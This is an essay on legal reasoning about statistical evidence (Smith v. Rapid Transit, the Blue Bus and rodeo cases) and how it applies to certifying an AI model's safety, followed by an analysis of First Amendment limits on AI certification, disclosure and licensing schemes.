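In February 1941, an oncoming bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. The bus didn't stop, and she couldn't identify it. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. In the classic case of Smith v. Rapid Transit (1945), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ruled against her because the bus could have been a private or chartered one. The court repeated an earlier case's example that, even if most of a year's cars are coloured rather than black, this does not warrant a finding that an undescribed car from that year is coloured.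 In the court's view, proof by a preponderance of the evidence required actual belief in the claim, not just favourable odds.

Philosophers and lawyers have since invented cleaner examples. In Tribe's Blue Bus case, a bus runs someone down, there is no useful witness, and the Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town. In a case devised by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, 501 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo got in without paying. The organisers sue one spectator and have no other evidence. Most people think the organisers should lose, even though the 50.1% probability that this spectator didn't pay meets the preponderance standard. The organisers could apparently win the same way against every spectator in turn, including the 499 who paid.

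Courts' reluctance to base liability on statistics alone is hard to explain as a demand for higher probability. If a witness who is right 70% of the time says the bus was blue, courts would accept the testimony as a basis for liability. They would typically not accept evidence that the blue bus company has a 70% market share, although both leave the same 30% chance of error.

One response is that courts' reluctance to rely on statistics alone is a bias, and that they would make fewer mistakes if they trusted statistics more and eyewitnesses less. Another is that the evidence in these cases is suspiciously thin. A claimant whose only evidence is a market share may not have looked for anything better, or may have found something unhelpful. This explanation is plausible for the Blue Bus case but not for the rodeo case, where there was no further evidence to find.

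### Three attempts to explain it

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that bare statistics lack the right causal connection to the truth. Thomson (1986) discusses a version of the taxi case in which Red Cab runs 60% of the taxis. The taxi's being red causes a witness to say it was red, whereas the company's market share has nothing to do with the accident. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout that summarises her point, a verdict based on market share would be right only by luck. The philosopher Lewis Ross treats her account as the prominent version of this view.

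Smith objects that testimony can also lack the causal connection Thomson requires. Suppose the witness is lying to hurt the company, and the bus belonged to someone else. The accident then didn't cause the testimony in the required way. But if nothing in court casts doubt on the witness, a verdict against the company is acceptable even though it is mistaken.

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, appeal to what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. If the bus had not been blue, a fairly reliable witness would probably not have said it was blue. But the Blue Bus company would still have had the same market share, so a court relying on that share would have reached the same verdict.

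They don't think this alone justifies the courts' reluctance. They ask readers to choose, for their own children, between a criminal justice system that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. In their view, choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge, because accuracy matters more. They repeat the charge of "knowledge fetishism" in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*.

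Enoch and colleagues justify the reluctance by its effect on behaviour. Suppose that 98% of the people at a stadium are gatecrashers and that courts convict on this figure alone. John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. He will be convicted either way, so he may as well save his money. If courts insist on evidence that depends on what John did, such as a video of him climbing the fence, he has a reason to pay. They adapt the argument from the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico, who used it to explain why courts distrust evidence of bad character. They accept that it works less neatly for the Blue Bus company, because a company's incentives depend on broader decisions, such as those about precautions and drivers' hours.

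Smith makes several objections to sensitivity. The lying witness is one counterexample, since the testimony would have been the same if the bus had been another company's. Some statistical evidence is also sensitive but still seems unfit for a conviction. Suppose looters carry 99 televisions out of a shop, one customer pays for a hundredth, and the police stop Joe with a television but know nothing else about him. If Joe stole his television on impulse, then without the theft he would not have had one, and there would have been no evidence against him. The evidence is therefore sensitive, but a court should not convict him on it. Smith's deeper objection is that a court can't tell whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive without first deciding whether he is guilty.

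The legal scholar Michael Pardo has argued that the law should instead care about safety, which in philosophy roughly means that a belief could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend their account against him in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* and question the value of safety.

Smith's own proposal is that courts require "normic support" in addition to a high probability. Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's falsity would need more explanation than its truth. If a witness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or a hallucination. If the evidence is that Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses, and the bus belonged to someone else, nothing needs explaining. A court can assess normic support from the evidence alone, which it can't do with sensitivity.

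The main difficulty for Smith's standard is the DNA "cold hit", in which the police find a suspect only by running a sample from the crime scene through a database. An innocent person could match by chance, without any further explanation, so the standard would rule out a conviction based on the match alone. Some American appeals courts have allowed such convictions, including one in a case where the chance of another source was one in a quintillion. Sensitivity handles these cases better, because a guilty person's DNA would probably not have been at the scene if that person had not committed the crime. Enoch and Fisher develop that side of the debate in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*. Smith accepts that the conflict with these rulings could count against his standard, and that he hasn't explained why the law should care about normic support.

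### Whether the reluctance carries over to certification

Most of the objection to statistical evidence in court doesn't seem to apply to certification. A refusal to certify Larch isn't a judgment that anyone did wrong, so it lacks what makes the verdict against the rodeo spectator feel unjust. Enoch and colleagues suggest that relying on statistics may not be suspect when people allocate resources or take precautions against harm. Drug regulators routinely rely on frequencies, and few people think this wrongs the drug companies.

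Larch's 500 replies also differ from a market share because they came from Larch itself. The same weights and filters will produce the replies that customers get, so the two sets of replies are causally connected in roughly the way Thomson wanted. The AI equivalent of a market share would be a figure about other models, for example that 95% of the models submitted last year turned out to be acceptable.

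Sensitivity concerns whether the result would have been different if Larch had been unsafe, and that question is still useful to a certifier. The answer is already contained in the probability of false certification, so a certifier who cares about accuracy has a reason to ask the question anyway. Smith's complaint that courts can't assess sensitivity is weaker here, because testers can run positive controls.

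Normic support is a poor fit for test counts, because a model just over the limit can always pass by luck, and such a pass needs no special explanation. If certifiers required normic support, no number of tests without a failure would be enough, and drug trials would fall short for the same reason. A safety case might do better. If experts had shown that Larch lacked some essential knowledge about pathogens, and it later gave usable help anyway, someone would have to explain how. That is a reason to ask developers why a model is safe as well as how often it failed, but it doesn't make the counts worthless.

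The worry about thin evidence applies more directly to certification. Larch's developer could have paid for tests in other languages, whereas the evidence in the rodeo case is missing through bad luck. A certifier should ask why the tests are missing and may reasonably hold their absence against the developer.

The argument from incentives applies to the prior odds. If a certifier starts with very low odds of danger because a company's earlier models were fine, the next model will pass with almost any test result, and the company has less reason to make it safe. But a company that can earn an easier path to certification also has a reason to build a good record. A sensible compromise might let the record reduce the amount of testing, but never replace a test of the model itself.

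Courts' reluctance to rely on group statistics alone applies in full once officials move from certifying products to punishing people. In Gujarat, 59% of the plants that independent engineers measured under the old audit system exceeded the limit for particulates, so on that figure alone any plant in the group was more likely than not to be breaking the law. An official could reasonably have used the figure to decide where to send inspectors, but fining plants without measuring their smoke would have treated the 41% that complied the same as the rest. Likewise, an AI agency that knew most developers hid failed test runs would have a good reason to audit Larch's developer, but it would need evidence about that developer before fining it.

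## Certification under free-speech law

A certifier with excellent evidence could still lose in an American court, because the First Amendment limits the government's power over speech. How much it limits a certification scheme depends on what the government does with its evidence about Larch. The government might publish its own finding, require the developer to publish results, forbid Larch's release without a certificate, or stop uncertified developers from calling their models safe, and courts treat these actions very differently.

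### The government's own finding

The First Amendment doesn't require the state to be neutral when it speaks for itself. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a Utah city displayed a donated Ten Commandments monument in a public park but refused one from Summum, a small religious group. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the city. It treated permanent monuments in the park as the city's own speech, whoever had paid for them, so the city could choose among them. A testing agency can likewise publish a finding that Larch meets standard S without giving equal space to critics who think the test is worthless.

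Cases are harder when a private party also contributes to the message. In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), the Court ruled five to four that Texas could refuse a specialty number plate with a Confederate flag, because people associate number plates with the state and Texas approved every design. In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Court ruled against Boston, which had let private groups raise flags outside City Hall 284 times in 12 years, with no record of a refusal, before it turned down a Christian flag. The justices considered the history of such displays, who the public would think was speaking, and how far the city controlled the message. Boston had barely reviewed the flags, so they were not government speech, and the city could not reject one for expressing a religious viewpoint.

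A certificate that officials write after their own tests would count as government speech on all these grounds. A private evaluator's report under SB 813 probably would not, since California neither sees the model nor endorses the result. So if California dropped an evaluator because officials disliked its conclusions, the state couldn't defend itself by saying the reports were its own speech.

*Matal v. Tam* (2017) shows that official registration doesn't turn private speech into government speech. The trademark office had refused to register the name of an Asian-American rock band, The Slants, under a law against disparaging trademarks. The government argued that registered trademarks are government speech. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the office doesn't invent or edit the marks, normally doesn't ask whether their message fits government policy, and tells the public that registration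 isn't approval. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that if registered trademarks were government speech, the government would be "babbling prodigiously and incoherently". He also warned that if a government seal of approval could turn private speech into government speech, officials could suppress views they disliked.

Unlike a trademark registration, a safety certificate expresses the government's approval. But *Tam* still limits the government-speech argument. The statement "Larch meets S" is the government's speech, but certifying Larch doesn't make its answers to users government speech too. An agency therefore couldn't make certification depend on the political slant of those answers and defend the requirement as its own speech.

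Officials also lose their freedom to speak when they use a finding as a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban books, but its letters mentioned possible prosecution, and police followed up by visiting distributors to ask what they had done. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to be lenient about insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed, holding that officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not use their regulatory power over third parties to punish or suppress its speech.

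An agency may announce that the AI model Larch failed its safety evaluation, then leave customers to react. It would take a much bigger legal risk if it sent the announcement to the company that hosts Larch with a reminder that the agency enforces the host's security obligations. Courts consider the official's wording, the official's power over the recipient, any mention of consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat. Larch's developer would still have to show that the pressure suppressed protected speech, and courts have not settled whether a model's outputs qualify.

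### Results that developers must publish

A law that makes a developer publish test results compels speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of review for such laws, including strict and intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts apply to commercial speech such as advertising, the law must directly advance a substantial government interest without being more extensive than necessary.

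The most lenient level of scrutiny comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose those potential costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may make commercial speakers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

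*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder to use. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court ruled 5–4 that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and abortion is a controversial topic. It also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres state in their advertisements that they had no licence, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and the notice was long enough to drown out a short advertisement. A legislature that wanted uncertified models to carry a similar warning would need better evidence of harm and a shorter notice.

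The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, has since decided several disclosure cases. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the judges suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing policies. But this law made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", so the court treated the reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny.

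On 9 November 2026, the same court drew a more useful distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which concerned two California laws on climate disclosure. One requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy and, from 2027, emissions from their suppliers and customers. The other requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court treated reporting of companies' own emissions as commercial speech because the figures are factual and bear on investment. It found that requirement probably constitutional under intermediate scrutiny.

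The court thought the rest probably unconstitutional. Emissions by suppliers and customers depend on the conduct of people the company doesn't control. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports call for predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation. The reports also call for value judgments on a contested political subject.

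Larch's raw result looks much more like a company's report of its own emissions than like a climate-risk report. "We sent 500 requests, and graders found usable help in none of the replies" is a fact about the developer's own product, and it helps customers compare models. "Larch is unlikely to contribute to an epidemic" is a prediction about what attackers will try and whether anything else will stop them. It also shares a weakness with the supplier figures, because people outside the company would cause the harm. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publicly disclose how they assess risks, so parts of the law may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than a law that required only counts.

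A count can still be controversial because graders must judge what "usable help" means, and experts may dispute whether a benchmark measures danger. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation in 2019, but later rejected cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. A legislature could reduce this problem by specifying the test and grading rules and requiring the developer to report the count, but not to call its model dangerous.

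In 2014 and again in 2015, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled against a regulation on minerals that might finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The regulation required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court objected to making a company tell customers that its products were ethically tainted. A rule that made Larch's developer describe Larch as "not found to be safe" would be open to much the same objection, even if the words were literally true.

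The state also needs evidence to win under intermediate scrutiny. The majority in *Sanchez* credited studies that found emissions reductions of about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting, but rejected California's separate argument about misleading speech because the record didn't support it. A state arguing that publishing test results makes developers fix problems would have to address the Belfer Center's finding that companies seldom document such fixes publicly. It would do better to argue mainly that customers need the information.

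Higher courts could still reject this approach. *Sanchez* was a preliminary, two-to-one ruling. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*, the dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, thought that facts about a company don't become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful. If the Supreme Court agreed with him, a requirement to publish test counts might face strict scrutiny too.

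### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The closest AI case concerns California's AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to post a general summary of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes personal information. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued that the law compelled it to speak and was an indirect attempt to influence the views its models express.

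Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to block California's AI training disclosure law, which xAI had challenged. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found nothing in the law's text aimed at the models' outputs. He treated the summaries it requires as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. He was tempted to call them factual and uncontroversial, but declined to apply *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside misleading advertising. Applying intermediate scrutiny, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but did not think this justified blocking the law now.

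xAI also claimed that publication would take its trade secrets without compensation. Bernal found that argument too general. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out, which makes it harder for xAI to show that its own burden is excessive. Supporters of the law, such as Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to an ingredient label.

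The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosures on drug prices and climate, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

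A victory for California would help a law on test results but wouldn't guarantee that courts would uphold it. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a product look harmful than about ones that describe how it works. If they are right, judges would be more cautious about disclosure of a failed pathogen test than of a list of data sources.

A state could avoid much of this risk by having developers send their results to an agency confidentially. As National Law Review's *Not Being an Ostrich Does Not Mean You Have to Crow* says, the law can require a board to know things that the government can't make the company say. The agency could then run its own tests and publish its findings, which would be government speech. The *Sanchez* court mentioned state-generated estimates as a less burdensome alternative to making companies report their suppliers'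 emissions. This approach would cost the state more, and the state would need the expertise to defend its own numbers.

### Forbidding release without a certificate

If releasing a model is speech, a licensing rule is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than almost any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test as Mark and Scher summarise it, a direct ban on publication requires a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. It may be possible to meet that test for weapons information. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after others published similar material.

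Courts give somewhat more room to administrative licensing. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, although Maryland conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and required three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected.
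- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

Most proposals for licensing AI put the burden of proof on the developer, which conflicts directly with *Freedman*, which puts it on the government. The difference would matter whenever test results are inconclusive, as with Kimi K3's one success in ten simulated attacks. A licensing agency could keep such a model off the market only if the developer carried the burden. The Senate's September draft would let officials object to a release but wouldn't require their approval first. This comes closer to *Freedman*, provided that officials have to go to court quickly.

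The Court has relaxed these rules for permits that don't depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because the city's standards were clear and unrelated to content, and applicants could go to court. Mark and Scher expect AI approval rules to survive as administrative restraints even if the First Amendment covers models.

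That seems too optimistic for standard S, because graders apply it by reading what the replies contain about pathogens. In October 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that protected workers who skipped their employer's meetings, because the law applied only when the employer gave opinions on politics or religion. Tallman's opinion in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026) concerns political speech by employers, so it is only an analogy. But a rule that blocks Larch's release because of the content of its replies on one topic looks similarly content-based. A standard for cyberattack could partly avoid this problem if it measured what an agent does, such as taking over machines on a simulated network, because breaking into a computer isn't speech.

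A certification requirement might survive even strict scrutiny. Preventing an epidemic is clearly a compelling government interest, and in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful methods, such as petitioning the United Nations. The government's main difficulty would be showing that the requirement is narrowly tailored. Keeping Larch off the market because of one harmful reply in a thousand would also suppress the 999 harmless ones, whereas a requirement to block pathogen requests would leave most of them available.

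### Source code and weights

Two disputes over encryption are the main precedents for treating software as speech. In one, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules classed it as a munition and required a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that source code, which programmers read and discuss, was expression, and that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The government also used export controls against Fable 5 in June 2026.

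*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding, but only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges must also consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest. What the code can do often decides the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

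Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, since engineers write and discuss them as text, but not the weights. They reason that people don't communicate by exchanging trillions of numbers, and that the numbers instruct a machine rather than a person. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the *Bernstein* court declined to protect. But the panel expressed no opinion on object code because the case didn't involve any, so *Bernstein* supports their argument less than they suggest.

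Mark and Scher's argument that people cannot read model weights would apply equally to a compressed film file, yet a law against distributing that file would plainly restrict speech, because the file lets people watch a film. They acknowledge that critics might call a language model's function inseparable from its expression. Whether the First Amendment protects weights may therefore depend mostly on whether it protects the model's outputs.

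### Are model outputs speech?

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at TechFreedom, a technology policy group that generally opposes regulation, argues for free-speech protection of language model output in *AI + 1A* (2026). His main argument rests on the rights of readers rather than speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected an American's right to receive communist propaganda from China without first having to ask the post office for it. The Court has also upheld people's right to receive religious leaflets, advertisements for drug prices, and books. Barthold argues that people who may receive ideas from a foreign adversary should also be free to receive them from a language model.

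Barthold uses *Smith v. California* (1959) to answer the objection that people have a right only to the information left after the government has regulated the developer. In that case, the Court refused to let a city punish a bookseller for an obscene book he might not have known about. Such a rule would have made booksellers stock only what they had inspected, and the public would have lost access to lawful books. A developer that faces penalties for some outputs could similarly restrict many harmless ones.

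Barthold also argues that developers make editorial choices when they select training data, set goals for the model's behaviour and decide what it should refuse. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that social media companies engage in expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts. Barthold adds that if outputs aren't speech at all, the government could dictate what models say about history or politics, and most users would never notice.

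The law professor Peter Salib argues the opposite in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), which Mark and Scher cite. When a model produces text, he argues, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The developer doesn't know what the model will produce and usually has no message to convey, since the same model will generate arguments for or against a claim on request. The output isn't the user's speech either, because asking for instructions is different from giving them. Salib accepts that limits on a tool can burden the people who use it to speak or learn, but he thinks courts should review such limits less strictly than limits on speech itself.

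Larch illustrates Salib's argument. Its developer trained it to refuse pathogen requests, so a reply that gives usable help is the opposite of what the developer wanted to say. Protecting that reply as the developer's editorial choice would be odd. The existing exceptions for dangerous speech also fit models badly, because many depend on the speaker's intent. If courts fully protected outputs but couldn't find an intention behind them, a model's instructions for an attack might receive more protection than a person's.

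Courts have barely begun to consider whether a language model's output is speech under the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her teenage son's suicide. The judge rejected the company's request to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that statement.

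Barthold's argument from the right to receive information seems the strongest on his side, and Salib doesn't fully answer it. Someone who asks a model about a war or an election has much the same interest in the answer whether or not a human wrote it. But that interest is weak when the information is a working method for making a pathogen, which a government might be able to restrict even in a book. A court could therefore protect ordinary answers through users' rights and still uphold a narrow rule like S. It would have more trouble upholding a licence that depended on everything a model might say.

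### Limits on safety claims

A legislature might leave uncertified models on the market but stop their developers from advertising them as safe. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), sellers of dietary supplements wanted to make four health claims, including that antioxidant vitamins may reduce the risk of certain cancers. The FDA refused because the claims lacked "significant scientific agreement", and it wouldn't consider disclaimers. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the agency, holding that the claims were at most potentially misleading and that the FDA had to consider whether the sellers could solve the problem with a disclaimer, such as a statement that the evidence was inconclusive or that the FDA didn't approve the claim.

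The court did not rule out banning a claim if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it, or if consumers would be misled even with a disclaimer. In either case, the government has to justify the ban. Larch's lack of a certificate doesn't show that a claim about it is false, so a ban on every safety claim about uncertified models would probably fail.

Suppose Larch's developer truthfully advertises that testers made 500 requests about pathogens and got no usable help. A state would have great difficulty banning this claim, but it could probably require the developer to add that the requests were all in English and that no public body had certified the model. The claim "Larch is safe" would be easier to restrict because readers would take it to cover far more than the test did, but officials would still have to explain why a disclaimer wasn't enough. A false claim to hold a certificate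 would be the easiest to ban because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising, although *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) protects some lies outside commerce.

Free-speech law limits a state's power to punish someone for truthfully claiming to hold a private certificate. In *Peel v. Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission* (1990), Illinois had disciplined a lawyer whose letterhead said that a private board had certified him as a trial specialist. The state argued that readers might think it had approved him. The Supreme Court ruled for the lawyer by five votes to four because the statement was true, and several justices suggested that the state could require a disclaimer instead. A developer that truthfully advertises an assessment by a "state-designated organization" could rely on *Peel*, but California could probably require it to add that the state hasn't endorsed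 the model.

An agency has more control over its own seal than over how developers describe a test, because it can set conditions for the seal's use, as a trademark owner does. If it doesn't want developers to shorten "tested for cyberattack only, version 1.2" to "government tested", it should therefore write the rule as a condition of displaying the seal, not as a general ban on describing the test.

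### A private evaluator's rating as opinion

If a private evaluator rates Larch highly and Larch then contributes to a disaster, the victims might sue the evaluator. The evaluator could argue that its rating was a protected opinion, a defense that credit-rating agencies have used for decades with mixed results.

In 1993, a school district in Colorado paid other agencies to rate its bonds. Moody's, which it hadn't hired, published a negative outlook for the district's finances, and some buyers withdrew. A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in *Jefferson County School District v. Moody's Investor's Services* (1999), because the assessment was too vague to be proved false.

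Credit rating agencies had less success with free-speech defenses after the financial crisis. In *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a claim over ratings of a complex investment. The ratings lacked the usual protection for speech on public matters because the agencies had given them only to a select group of investors. The judge added that even an opinion can be fraudulent if the agency doesn't believe it or has no factual basis for it. A California appeals court took a similar approach in 2014 when it let the state pension fund CalPERS sue Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

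An evaluator that takes payment from Larch's developer and shares its report with a few business customers looks much more like the agencies in *Abu Dhabi* than like Moody's in Colorado. One that publishes unpaid ratings of every major model would have a better defence. Evaluators who worry about lawsuits also have a reason to be vague, because "Larch appears low-risk" is harder to prove false than "our graders found no usable help in 500 replies". A state that designates evaluators could counter this by requiring them to report counts and methods alongside any overall rating.

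### Designs in order of legal risk

The table ranks the main designs from the lowest First Amendment risk to the highest. It does not cover other grounds for a challenge, such as trade secrets, and the order of the middle entries is debatable.

| Design | First Amendment risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agency publishes its own test result or certificate | Very low | Government speech, if officials don't threaten anyone |
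| The state designates private evaluators | Low | Competence is a neutral ground, but officials may not punish an evaluator for its views |
| A ban on false claims to hold a certificate | Low | No protection for misleading advertising |
| Confidential reporting of test results to an agency | Fairly low | Little public speech, if the agency asks for facts |
| Short disclaimers on uncertified safety claims | Moderate | *Pearson* favours them, but *NIFLA* requires a real harm |
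| Developers must publish test counts | Moderate | Probably commercial speech under *Sanchez* |
| Developers must publish judgments about risk | High | Probably strict scrutiny under *Sanchez* |
| A ban on all safety claims about uncertified models | High | *Pearson* requires officials to consider disclaimers first |
| No release without a certificate | Highest if outputs are speech, low if not | Prior restraint |

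Licensing ranks last because the government could lose the whole scheme in court, but its risk is also the hardest to estimate. If courts accept Salib's view, a licensing rule might face no more free-speech difficulty than the FAA's certification of aircraft. A legislature that wants licensing anyway could prepare for either result by limiting the standard to a few severe harms, measuring actions rather than words where possible, and letting a developer release a version with the dangerous capability blocked. Officials would also have to prove their case in court within weeks.

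The last of these precautions is the most demanding, since proving that a model exceeds a low harm rate takes extensive testing. A legislature might place that burden on the government only for outright bans on release, and leave it on the developer for voluntary certificates, because refusing a certificate doesn't suppress speech.

A legislature should also keep legally risky provisions separate from safer ones. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether California's emissions law can survive without the requirement to report suppliers' emissions, even though the law has a clause stating that its other parts should survive if one fails. WilmerHale warns that if the law can't survive, the requirement for companies to report their own emissions could fall too, although the Ninth Circuit found it probably constitutional. A legislature that cares most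 about publishing test results would be safer passing that requirement in a separate act from any licensing rule.

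## The objection that government becomes the arbiter of truth

A certification scheme could survive every First Amendment challenge and still be a bad idea. Courts set the legal limits on officials' power to call a model safe, but critics also worry about how officials will use that power within those limits.

Suppose a legislature adopts standard S, which covers only help with pathogens. A few years later, during an epidemic, officials reason that bad medical advice can kill people too, and add a rule that a safe model must not spread dangerous misinformation about the disease. Larch's graders then need a list of correct answers about where the disease came from, how well masks work and whether schools should close. Scientists are still working on the first two questions, and the third depends partly on how much people value schooling. Every developer that wants the certificate will train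 its model to give the official answers anyway. Officials could also grade an opponent's model strictly and an ally's leniently, and the standard is so vague that this would be hard to prove.

Something similar has happened without a certificate. In February 2021 Facebook, after consulting health bodies including the World Health Organization, began removing claims that Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped removing them in May, as President Biden ordered a new intelligence review that included the possibility of a laboratory accident. Users could not argue for the claim on Facebook for more than three months, whether or not it was true.

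*Censorship's Next Frontier*, a December 2024 report by the Republican majority staff of the House Judiciary Committee, accused the Biden administration of pushing AI companies towards censorship in the name of preventing bias and misinformation. The staff wanted the government to stay out of companies' decisions on those subjects, and warned against regulation that gives officials leverage over developers. The report was a partisan attack, but its argument applies whichever party is in office. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. The official list of AI risks was to change because of an election rather than new knowledge about AI, though supporters could describe the change as taking politics out of the framework.

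### The Ministry of Truth and the list of medals

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military decorations even if the liar gained nothing. The Supreme Court struck the law down six to three. In *United States v. Alvarez*, Kennedy (2012) wrote for four of the justices that a power to punish falsehood as such "has no clear limiting principle", because the government could keep adding subjects on which false statements are punishable. He compared that power to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

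The phrase "arbiter of truth" appears in the dissent, which FindLaw reproduces. Justice Samuel Alito would have upheld the law because whether someone holds a medal is a hard fact that the speaker knows. But he thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on philosophy, religion, history and the social sciences, even where most scholars agree. He asked how certain officials would have to be that a statement about history was false before they could ban it, and who should make that calculation. Legislators writing a certification law must answer much the same questions when they set a standard of proof and choose a decision-maker.

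None of the opinions objected to an official record of the facts. Kennedy recommended a searchable government database of medal winners as a better way to expose liars than prosecuting them. Justice Stephen Breyer, who cast one of the two other votes against the law, also thought an accurate public register might be enough. He worried that prosecutors would go after speakers the government disliked. Within weeks, the Pentagon opened a website listing some recipients, and in 2013 Congress passed a narrower law against lying about medals to get money or another tangible benefit.

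*Alvarez* therefore supports objections to punishing developers for what their models say, but offers only weak support for objections to a published finding. Alito did see a problem with the register, because the Defense Department had said it could list only certain top awards made since 2001, and people might wrongly accuse veterans who were missing from it. A register of certified models could similarly mislead people about models that are missing.

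### What Mill would have allowed

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a policy stating that AI companies could be deceiving customers if they distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that a company could comply by disclosing, clearly and repeatedly, that its system puts other aims ahead of the truth and accuracy the FTC believes users expect.

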